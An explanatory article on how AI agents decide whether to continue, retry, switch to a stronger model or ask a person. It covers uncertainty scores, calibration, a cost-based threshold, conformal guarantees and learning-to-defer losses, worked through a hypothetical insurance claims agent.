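# When an AI agent should retry, switch models or ask a person: routing on predicted failure

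## The choice an agent faces at each step

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching or running a command, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Most useful tasks take several steps, and the output of each step feeds the steps after it. This chain of steps is called a pipeline. The model that performs a step is that step's component model, and a pipeline may use one model throughout or a different one for each step. A run is one complete attempt at the task.

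Insurers already use pipelines like this. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work and a security agent protects the data. Four others check that the policy covers the loss, look for a storm that matches the claim, check for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then writes up the decisions, and a person decides whether to pay.

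In Nemo, a person handles the last step of every claim, but fully automated processing handled 49.7% of Allianz's pet insurance claims in Germany in 2025, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In its automated claims processing, Allianz sends a case to a human expert when the system is uncertain, but that doesn't settle how uncertain the system must be.

### The five options

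Routing means choosing what the agent does next at a step. The agent can accept the component model's output and carry on to the next step, retry with the same model, switch to a stronger, usually more expensive model, ask a person, or abandon the run. The model or person that takes over the step is called the fallback, and handing the step over is called escalating or deferring.

Agents in research systems already do most of this. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) cites work in which an agent's uncertainty triggers a tool call, a request for help, reflection or a hand-over to a stronger model. The decision to stop depends on the budget as well as the chance of error. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), a controller that monitors an agent at a computer terminal can "abandon" tasks that the agent is very unlikely to finish within its remaining budget.

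DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that when an agent makes a tool call or commits a change, it is also choosing not to ask for guidance.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule of thumb for practitioners, which is that an agent should ask a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own. The last two conditions are easy to check, but estimating the chance of success and choosing the threshold both take some work.

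### Where the estimate comes from

There are five usual sources, and they differ a good deal in price.

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, so a program can average these probabilities into a score for the step with little extra computation. But the score measures certainty about wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" compete for probability although they are the same answer. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

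A developer can get stated confidence from text alone, by prompting the model to give a number from 0 to 100 along with its action. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected these numbers from five open-weight models on long research tasks, mostly web searches. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes better than every token-probability measure they tried, in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. It was a much weaker signal earlier in the run.

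Measuring agreement between repeated samples takes the most compute. The agent does the same thing several times and uses the share of attempts that reach the same result as its confidence score. Eight attempts take eight times as much compute as one, yet in the same experiments most agreement scores still performed worse than stated confidence. Agreement is also hard to define for actions, since two differently written database queries may return the same rows. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions. Agreement tracked correctness slightly better overall, but stated confidence was the better guide to which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be noise.

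A monitor is a separate predictor that reads a run in progress and estimates the chance that the run will fail. It can be a small classifier or a second language model instructed to look for problems. Using a second model costs more than asking the agent's own model for an estimate, and the second model may miss the same errors.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's success from its internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, averaged the activations at each point where a coding agent chose an action, compressed the average to 64 numbers and fitted a simple logistic model. The probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs labelled runs to learn from and access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. Results also vary with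 the setting. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), similar probes were informative after one round of a game but close to chance after one round of a shopping task with a different model.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so calling a model "well calibrated" means little without saying which number was checked.

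### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate can be good in two quite separate ways.

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the steps rated 90% likely to be right are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which a perfect score is zero. Predictions are grouped into bins by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between each bin's mean prediction and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin.

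Discrimination is a predictor's ability to tell failures from successes. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a random failure a higher risk score than a random success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose an agent makes five runs and two fail. A monitor gives the failures risk scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the successes 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

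Halving every score doesn't change the order of the runs, so discrimination is unaffected and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because the average predicted risk drops to 18% when 40% of the runs failed.

A predictor can also be well calibrated but unable to separate successes from failures. Lin and colleagues point out that one that always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but has this problem. A recalibrated token-probability score came close to this on Python tasks for one of the three small coding models that Mammen and colleagues tested. Its calibration error was only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The probe on the same runs had a higher calibration error, 0.040, but an AUROC of 0.78, so choosing between them by calibration alone would have meant choosing the less useful predictor.

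Miscalibration is the easier of the two faults to repair, given enough labelled runs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review finished software patches and estimate the chance that each was correct. When GPT-5.2-Codex both wrote and reviewed the patches, it predicted 73% success on average, but 35% of the patches worked. A standard correction fitted to past outcomes cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of correction cannot raise the AUROC, which was 0.58, because it rescales and shifts the scores without changing their order.

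A predictor can have a high AUROC just by telling hard tasks from easy ones, but that doesn't help an agent judge whether a particular attempt has gone wrong and needs a retry. Within-task AUROC removes that advantage by comparing only failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to separate right from wrong attempts at a single question.

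### The cost rule

Given an estimate, the threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the chance that the acting model is right at this step and L the loss if it is wrong. Carrying on then costs, on average,

(1 − p)L.

Let q be the chance that the fallback is right on the same case and c the extra cost of using it. Escalating costs

c + (1 − q)L.

Escalating is cheaper when c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L. Cancel the L on both sides, divide by L and rearrange, and the condition becomes

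p < q − c/L.

The fallback is worth using only if its chance of success exceeds the acting model's by more than c/L, where c is the fallback's price and L is the loss it might prevent. If it is no more likely to succeed, it isn't worth using at any price above zero.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for the last step of an agent's work. At earlier steps, continuing also incurs the cost of the remaining steps. This raises the threshold, so an agent with a lot of costly work ahead should hand over more readily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the special case of a person who is always right (q = 1), where the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. This is closely related to Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may decline to answer. With this threshold, if an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.75.

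Language models have different default thresholds for escalating a decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, with a note on how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. For two other models, the fitted figure was above 100%. The models had no information about how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds was strictly wrong, but a firm that doesn't set its own threshold gets the model's default.

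The same comparison applies to the other options. A retry is a fallback where c is the cost of one more attempt and q is the chance that the second attempt is right when the first looks doubtful. That chance may be low if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For stopping, c is whatever is lost by leaving the task undone. Irreversible actions differ mainly in having a very large L, so c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises almost to q. The flat rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is stricter, because the agent asks a person about irreversible actions however high p is. That is reasonable if nobody trusts the estimate of p in the range where it would affect the decision.

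### A claims agent with five steps

A hypothetical insurance agent, simpler than Nemo, handles a claim in five steps: it extracts the facts from the documents, checks coverage, confirms the event, screens for fraud and calculates the payout. At the coverage check, its component model has p = 0.90, and a wrong answer costs L = $200, including any damage to later steps. All the figures are invented.

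If an agent has a 90% chance of being right and a mistake costs $200, carrying on has an expected cost of 0.10 × $200 = $20. A human reviewer costs $12 and is right 97% of the time, so asking has an expected cost of $12 + 0.03 × $200 = $18, which is $2 less. Asking is cheaper whenever the agent's chance of being right is below 0.97 − 12/200 = 0.91.

The margin is thin, because carrying on would be cheaper if a wrong answer cost less than about $171 or if the reviewer were right on fewer than 96% of claims like this one.

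A stronger model costs $0.50 and is right 95% of the time on average. Its expected cost is $0.50 + 0.05 × $200 = $10.50, which seems cheaper than both.

The stronger model's average accuracy may overstate how often it is right on the claims the agent sends it. Those claims are hard for the first model, and they may well be hard for the stronger one too, because the documents are ambiguous or because the two models learned from similar data. If one claim in five is of this kind, and the stronger model is right on 85% of those and 97.5% of the rest, its average is still 95%. But the expected cost on the claims it receives is $0.50 + 0.15 × $200 = $30.50, about 50% more than doing nothing.

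| Choice at the coverage check | Extra cost | Chance of being right | Expected cost | Worth it if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | none | 0.90 | $20.00 | n/a |
| Human reviewer | $12.00 | 0.97 | $18.00 | 0.91 |
| Stronger model, average figure | $0.50 | 0.95 | $10.50 | 0.9475 |
| Stronger model, hard claims only | $0.50 | 0.85 | $30.50 | 0.8475 |

The stronger model is worth fifty cents only if it is right on more than 90.25% of the hard claims. Its price hardly matters here, and the choice depends almost entirely on q for the cases in hand. A published average does not provide that number.

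The same figures show how much money discrimination can save. Suppose 0.90 is only the average over all coverage checks, and that half of them have p = 0.98 and half have p = 0.82. An estimator that always returns 0.90 is calibrated, but it sends every claim to the reviewer at $18 each. An estimator that can tell the two groups apart carries on with the easy half at $4 each and sends only the other half to the reviewer. The average is then $11 per claim, if the reviewer is equally good on both groups, and the reviewer's workload is halved.

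Researchers and engineers disagree about which of these quantities is worth the effort, and they take five approaches. The first is to trust the model's own uncertainty, estimating p well and escalating when it falls below a set threshold. The second is to compare that uncertainty with the fallback, which requires estimating q case by case. The third is to assess the whole run, on the view that a single step reveals too little about where the task is heading. The fourth is to retry first and check the result, which puts the effort into a good test of the output. The fifth is to judge the task's difficulty before the run starts and give it to a suitable model.

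## Escalate when the acting model is unsure

The simplest way to route is to escalate whenever the acting model's uncertainty passes a fixed threshold.

The cost rule shows when this is enough. Escalating pays when p is below q − c/L. If the fallback is about equally reliable on every case, and if errors and hand-overs cost about the same each time, then q, L and c are constants and only p varies from step to step. One fixed threshold on p is then the best possible rule. (The next section deals with fallbacks that are much better on some cases than on others.)

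This rule is also the easiest to build. It needs no trained router and no record of which cases the fallback gets right, and token probabilities take almost no extra compute to use. A developer who replaces the fallback only has to raise or lower the threshold, whereas a case-by-case record of the old fallback's mistakes would be out of date.

The score can be any number that ranks the steps by how likely they are to fail. It doesn't have to be a probability, because the developer can choose the cut-off by counting the errors on either side of it.

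### Declining to answer

Selective prediction, which lets a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, is much older than language models. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based version to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's classifier gives the most probable label, or no answer if that label's probability is too low.

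If the probabilities are exact, no rule that declines equally often makes fewer errors on average than declining the cases where the model is least likely to be right. Suppose a rule answers a case where the model is 80% likely to be right and declines one where it is 90% likely. Swapping the two keeps the number of answers the same and reduces the expected number of errors by 0.1. A swap like this would improve any rule that doesn't decline the least likely cases first.

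El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off as a curve in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Each threshold gives one point on the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose that 1,000 of the hypothetical claims agent's policy checks fall into four groups by confidence. The model is right on 99% of the top 400, 96% of the next 300, 83% of the next 200 and 50% of the last 100, which gives the same 90% average as before. The reviewer still costs $12 and is right 97% of the time in every group, and an error still costs $200.

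| Checks the agent handles itself | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk | Average cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | $20.00 |
| Most confident 900 | 90% | 50 | 5.6% | $11.80 |
| Most confident 700 | 70% | 16 | 2.3% | $8.60 |
| Most confident 400 | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | $11.60 |

The row with 70% coverage is the cheapest. Its cut-off separates the 96% group from the 83% group, which fall on either side of the 0.91 threshold worked out earlier. Lowering coverage to 40% reduces the risk further but costs more than it saves. On the 300 extra checks, the agent would make 12 errors and the reviewer would make 9, so the firm would pay $3,600 to prevent three errors that would cost $600 in total.

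Sending 300 checks to the reviewer at random would leave the risk on the other 700 at 10%. The average cost would be $19.40, hardly better than never asking. Nearly all the benefit in this example comes from choosing the right checks, so random escalation at the same rate is a good baseline for judging any uncertainty score.

A developer may want a promise about the error rate as well as a good trade-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv supplied one in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user names a maximum risk and an acceptable chance that the promise fails. The method then searches labelled cases that the model has not trained on for a threshold at which the observed errors, plus a margin for luck, stay under the maximum. On the ImageNet image collection, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the classifier still answered almost 60% of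 cases. (An answer counted as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five.)

If a threshold chosen in advance accepts 300 test steps without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 steps without an error. Labelling that many steps weakens the main reason to use the rule, which is that it needs little labelled data.

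### Turning token probabilities into one score

A classifier gives one probability for its answer, but a language model gives one for every token. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) studied how to combine the token probabilities to determine whether a small model should pass a question to a larger one.

Multiplying the token probabilities, or equivalently adding their logarithms, gives the probability of the whole answer. This translates Chow's rule directly, but it penalises long answers. Four tokens at 0.90 each have a product of 0.66, while forty tokens at 0.97 each have a product of 0.30. The longer answer looks much less certain, although each of its tokens has a higher probability.

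Averaging the logarithms removes this effect, but Gupta and colleagues found that it tends to over-correct, so short answers get passed on too often. An average can also hide one bad token. Suppose a forty-token answer states the payout on a claim, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to every token except the amount, which gets 0.30. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical token probability of 0.96. An answer with every token at 0.96 would get the same score, even though only the first answer has an obvious weak spot, in the amount the customer cares about.

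Gupta and colleagues instead use quantiles of the token scores. The lowest quantile is the score of the least certain token, which would be 0.30 for the first answer and 0.96 for the second. Higher quantiles are less sensitive to a single odd word. On classification, question answering and translation tasks, quantiles often did better than sums and averages, but no single quantile worked best everywhere. So they trained a small model to combine several quantiles, and it was the most consistent of the methods they compared. However, it needs training data, which makes the method less simple. Adding internal signals from the larger model helped further, but a rule that uses them no longer depends only on the acting model.

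Length matters less for agents because many of their actions are short. Choosing from a list of permitted commands is close to classification.

### Two models in one agent

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the threshold rule inside an agent. By default, a small model handles each step, first writing out its reasoning and then selecting an action in a separate call. If its uncertainty about the action is above the threshold, a large model reasons about the step from scratch, and the agent takes that model's action without further checks.

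They first had to decide where to measure uncertainty. They ran one small model, Qwen3-80B, on 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to find an egg, heat it and put it away. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,555 of the resulting 2,411 steps correct and 856 incorrect. The researchers then checked how well various scores separated the correct steps from the incorrect ones.

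Uncertainty about the action was a better signal than uncertainty about the reasoning. Average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, had an AUROC of 0.71 on actions and 0.60 on reasoning. Perplexity, which is based on the average token log-probability, scored 0.68 and 0.62. The plain sum of log-probabilities showed only a small gap, at 0.70 and 0.68. Methods that sample several actions and measure how much they differ took more compute and did worse, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.67.

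These labels are somewhat subjective. GPT-5.2 marked a step as incorrect if it repeated an earlier search or strayed from the task, so many of the "errors" wasted a step but did no damage. GPT-5.2 is also one of the large models in the main experiment, so the scores partly measure agreement with the fallback model's own criteria for a good step.

Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold by budget. They chose a target of five large-model calls per run, went through the uncertainty scores from the same 100 runs, and picked the value that would have produced closest to five calls on average. This needs no labels and no calls to the large model. It also takes no account of c or L, so the threshold shows what the developer is willing to spend and not what an error would cost. In use, the agent made fewer calls than planned, about 3.6 per run on ALFWorld with GPT-5.2, partly because the large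 model's actions changed the later steps. (A later section returns to this drift.)

The main tests used 400 ALFWorld runs and 200 runs in MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. A run failed if it was unfinished after 50 steps. Perplexity was the best score overall, despite having the lowest AUROC of the three token scores on actions. The baseline called the large model at random, at a rate set to hit the same target. The figures for Qwen3-80B as the small model are these:

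| Task and large model | Small model alone | Random calls | Calls chosen by perplexity | Large model alone | Part of the gain due to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 3.8 of 12.5 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 3.0 of 10.7 points |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 2.0 of 9.5 points |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% | 4.0 of 8.5 points |

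On ALFWorld, the agent did about as well as GPT-5.2 alone while making only 15% as many calls to it (1,447 instead of 9,898). On MiniGrid, it made 18% as many calls and scored four points lower than GPT-5.2.

Most of the improvement would have happened without any uncertainty signal. On ALFWorld, random calls account for about 70% of the gain and perplexity adds the rest. The extra 3.8 points with GPT-5.2 could be luck, since they amount to about 15 runs out of 400 and the standard deviations are 1.1 points for perplexity and 2.6 for random calls. Luck is less likely to explain all four differences, and Piatrashyn and colleagues report that the uncertainty signal also beat random calls with the other small models. The MiniGrid rows probably understate the signal's value, because the random baseline made more calls there (892 against 697 with GPT-5.2).

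Random calls help much more here than in the claims example, probably because each run gives the fallback many chances. A stuck agent may need only one sensible action to make progress again, and three or four random calls in a run of 25 steps have a fair chance of supplying it. A wasted call also does little harm because the fallback is cheap.

The savings are easier to trust than the accuracy figures. The 400 ALFWorld runs cost $9.22 with the small model alone, $16.25 with perplexity-based calls to GPT-5.2 and $45.21 with GPT-5.2 throughout, so the mixed agent was 64% cheaper than the large model. But the saving depends on model prices. With Llama3.3-70B as the small model, whose input tokens cost nearly six times as much, the mixed agent cost $30.76, only 32% less than GPT-5.2 throughout.

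Perplexity-based calls cost slightly more than random ones because they came later in the run, when the agent had a longer history to send. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes less certain as a bad run gets worse. Some of the signal's AUROC may therefore come from distinguishing late steps in stuck runs from early steps in healthy ones. That is useful, but a warning before the agent got stuck would help more.

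An agent can also ask the small model directly, which avoids having to train a router. In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model reports at each step whether it is making meaningful progress. If it reports that it isn't, a larger model takes over for a few steps, and for longer if the trouble continues. On 289 Chinese web-research questions, with one pair of models, the small model alone scored 18.3% and the large model alone scored 34.6%. The combination scored 33.9% and ran 1.36 times as fast as the large model.

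Switching at random between the same two models scored 22.3% and achieved only a quarter of the gain. The uncertainty signal appears to help much more here than in ReDAct, but the comparison is less clean because AgentCollab also has the large model plan the task at the start and keeps using it for several steps at a time. The random baseline does neither.

### Asking a person, with a guarantee

Unlike those two agents, the robot planner KnowNo comes with a guarantee about how often it will succeed. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built it for ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

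KnowNo turns each step into a multiple-choice question. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Because every answer is a single token, the length of an action's description doesn't distort its score.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses any score to choose a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios in which they knew the right action. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method sets the threshold so that the right action scored at or above it in 341 of the 400. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. It acts if only one is left, and if there are several, it shows them to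 a person, who picks one.

The guarantee follows from ranking all 401 scores. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its right action is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its probability of reaching the cut-off is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

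Poor scores can make more work for the person without breaking the guarantee. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, it was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. The planner still chose correctly in 87% of scenarios, above its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the main model.

#### From one step to a whole plan

The counting argument fails for a plan with several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are no longer independent draws from one source. One valid option is to divide the permitted error among the steps. With three steps and a 25% limit on failed plans, each step could fail at most 8.3% of the time. This is usually too strict, because difficult plans tend to have trouble at more than one step and this method counts each of those failures separately.

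KnowNo instead treats the whole plan as one case. It scores each calibration plan by the lowest score the right action gets at any step. If the right actions score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the plan's score is 0.4. KnowNo then chooses the cut-off from these plan scores as before.

The robot can apply that cut-off one step at a time, without seeing the rest of the plan. The lowest score in a plan reaches the cut-off only if every score does. So if the lowest score reaches the cut-off in 75% of plans, the robot's options include the right action at every step of those plans. The person keeps the robot on the right path until the first step where the right action is missing, so calibration plans made up only of correct steps are enough.

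Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which the instructions revealed. The target success rate was 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler threshold method, tuned to the same planning success, asked at 72% of steps and in every trial.

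The guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly (q = 1). This assumption is reasonable when the robot asks about a preference, because the person is the authority on which bowl they meant. It is less reasonable for a claims reviewer, who can also misread a policy. A stronger model might do no better than the first one on the question about the bowl, because the missing information isn't in the instruction. The guarantee also covers only the plan, so a robot can fail by dropping the bowl without violating it.

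Piatrashyn and colleagues also object that scoring every possible action takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. Ren and colleagues spent about four hours labelling 400 examples in the multi-step setting. That seems modest for a robot that does one kind of job, but a general-purpose agent would need examples from every kind of task it might meet.

### Confidently wrong steps

The main objection to this approach is that a threshold can't catch a step that is wrong but looks certain. In the claims example, four of the 100 errors are in the most confident group, and the agent would have to send nearly everything to the reviewer to find them. Real signals are often worse. For example, ReDAct's scores had an AUROC of only about 0.7.

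These errors also tend to come in groups. A model that misreads one clause of a policy may apply that misreading with full confidence to every claim that involves the clause. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An insurer with enough labelled claims of each type could similarly set a threshold for each type.

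The simple rule can partly account for confident mistakes if the developer sets its threshold from observed outcomes. When such mistakes are common in the calibration data, the threshold becomes stricter and the agent asks more often, as happened with GPT-3.5. But this only limits the average error rate. An agent that meets an overall limit of 5% errors could still be wrong on half of its flood claims if flood claims are rare.

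Another answer is to make confident mistakes less common. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) trained a small model for use in a cascade. They ignored every training token that both the small model and the large one predicted wrongly, so the small model used its capacity on things it could learn. It became more accurate on the examples where it was confident, and on a set of language-understanding tasks the two models together gained about two percentage points of accuracy for the same compute. The method requires the large model's predictions during training, and it would probably be worth doing some retraining of the small model whenever the large one changes.

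The best answer may be that the objection applies only to the score, not the rule. A developer can put any better estimate of p into the same comparison, such as one from the activation probe that Mammen and colleagues tested. A probe also uses only the acting model's activations, so it wouldn't require any data about the fallback. Some errors will leave no trace in the activations either, and for those the agent needs evidence from outside the model, such as a test of its output.

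## Escalate when the fallback is expected to do better

A threshold on the acting model's confidence doesn't account for whether the fallback would do better, even though q can vary from case to case just as p does. A claim with a missing page is hard for a small model, but a stronger model that reads the same documents won't have the page either.

Suppose the claims agent's 1,000 coverage checks are of three kinds. On 700 routine claims, the agent's model and the stronger model are each right 98% of the time. On 200 claims with long policies, the agent's model is right 77% of the time and the stronger model 95%. On 100 claims with missing documents, the agent's model is right 60% of the time and the stronger model 55%. As before, the agent's model is right 90% of the time overall, an error costs $200 and the stronger model costs $0.50 per check.

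| Checks sent to the stronger model | Number sent | Errors in total | Average cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $20.00 |
| Least confident 100 | 100 | 105 | $21.05 |
| Least confident 300 | 300 | 69 | $13.95 |
| All | 1,000 | 69 | $14.30 |
| Only long policies | 200 | 64 | $12.90 |

Even if the agent's confidence ranks the three kinds of claim perfectly, a threshold sends the claims with missing documents first, and sending those is worse than sending nothing. No threshold can send the long policies alone, because they are in the middle of the ranking.

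Sometimes a model's confidence barely distinguishes between cases. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained a network to predict from medical records whether patients had additional illnesses. The entropy of its predictions was zero for 86% of patients, so a rule based on uncertainty could pass at most 14% of them to an expert. The best F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.73 with this rule, compared with 0.70 for the network alone.

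### The deferral loss

Learning to defer means training the rule that decides between model and fallback on data about both. For each past case, the developer needs the right answer and the answer the fallback gave. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss for the whole system. If the model acts, the system pays for the model's errors. If it defers, it pays for the fallback's errors and any fee. In money, one case costs

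L if the model acts and is wrong, and nothing if it acts and is right;

c + L if the system defers and the fallback is wrong, and c if it defers and the fallback is right.

Training should minimise the average of this over all cases. The best possible rule is then the cost rule, with both chances estimated for each case: defer when

q − p > c/L.

Mozannar and Sontag prove this for a fallback with no fee.

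The fallback may have information that the model lacks. A radiologist may have the patient's history, and a claims reviewer can phone the customer. Here q is the fallback's success rate across cases that give the model the same input. The system can therefore learn that reviewers do well on claims with missing documents without access to what they find out on the phone.

### A loss that a network can learn from

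The deferral loss is easy to calculate but very hard to minimise. Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The deferral loss jumps when a decision flips, but a small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the number of errors stays the same and there is no way to tell which direction would reduce it.

The standard remedy is a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. A surrogate is consistent (often called Bayes-consistent) if minimising it also minimises the real loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. A surrogate that isn't consistent could lead to the wrong deferral rule however much data the developer collected.

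Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Suppose a coverage check can answer full cover, partial cover or no cover. The network scores each of these and "defer", and the softmax function turns the four scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The system takes the option with the largest share.

The loss for one training case is

−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer"),

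with the second term included only if the fallback was right on that case. When the fallback was wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the fallback was right, the two terms compete, because the shares have a fixed total.

This competition produces the right rule. Suppose many cases look alike to the network. Full cover is right in 60% of them, partial cover in 30% and no cover in 10%, and the reviewer is right in 80%. The average loss is then a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the four shares, with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.80. It is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1.80, so the shares are 33%, 17%, 6% and 44%, and the system defers because the reviewer's share is the largest.

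In general, the best answer gets a share of p/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). "Defer" gets the larger share exactly when q is larger than p, which proves consistency.

Mozannar and Sontag also let the developer reduce the weight of the first term on cases that the fallback got right. Training then focuses more on the cases that the fallback got wrong.

### Training the two parts together

A simpler method is to train the model as usual, train a second predictor to estimate q, and defer when q is higher. This is also consistent, but the model doesn't adapt to the fallback, which matters when the model is too simple to be good at everything.

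Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate answers with a straight line. No straight line can separate the answers in the larger group, but the expert gets all of them right. A line could separate the answers in the smaller group well. A model trained alone is trained to reduce its average error over both groups, so it is likely to end up with a line that fits neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one.

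Their own surrogate can fail in this situation. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic problem that a linear model and a linear deferral rule could together solve without errors, but none of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair. The consistency guarantee did not help because it applies only to models that can fit any pattern.

When the model and the fallback are both right, either choice is correct, but the 2020 surrogate still penalizes a small share for either one. Its loss is lowest when the shares are split 50–50, and even then it is about 1.39. A system with no errors can therefore have a higher surrogate loss than one that makes some.

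Mozannar and colleagues instead add the two shares before taking the logarithm:

−2 log(share of the right answer + share of "defer"),

again counting "defer" only if the fallback was right. This loss approaches zero as soon as the shares go to any combination of correct options. It is realizable-consistent, which means that if the chosen type of model contains a pair with no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. (The type of model must allow all its scores to be scaled up, as linear models and many neural networks do.)

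However, minimising the loss may be infeasible. Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They also give an exact method based on integer programming, but it only works for problems of moderate size.

They could not determine whether the new loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and described a family of losses with both properties. Bayes-consistency covers flexible models on any data, while realizable H-consistency covers restricted models on data where perfect performance is possible. Most real routers are restricted models working on data where perfect performance is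 impossible, so neither guarantee fully applies to them.

### Several fallbacks

An agent can often choose between a stronger model and a person. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, extend the surrogate by giving each fallback its own "defer" score. The weight on each score is 1 minus the total cost of using that fallback on the case, where the total includes both its error and its fee. If an error counts as 1, this weight averages q − c/L, so the fee enters just as it does in the cost rule. (The proofs assume costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

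The best choice is the option with the highest value after fees. For the three kinds of claim, with a reviewer who costs $12 and is right 97% of the time on each kind, the values are:

| Kind of claim | Carry on (p) | Stronger model (q − c/L) | Reviewer (q − c/L) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.980 | 0.9775 | 0.910 | Carry on |
| Long policy | 0.770 | 0.9475 | 0.910 | Stronger model |
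| Missing documents | 0.600 | 0.5475 | 0.910 | Reviewer |

This lowers the average cost to $6.70 per check. Sending both difficult kinds to the reviewer would cost $8.20, and using only the stronger model would cost at least $12.90.

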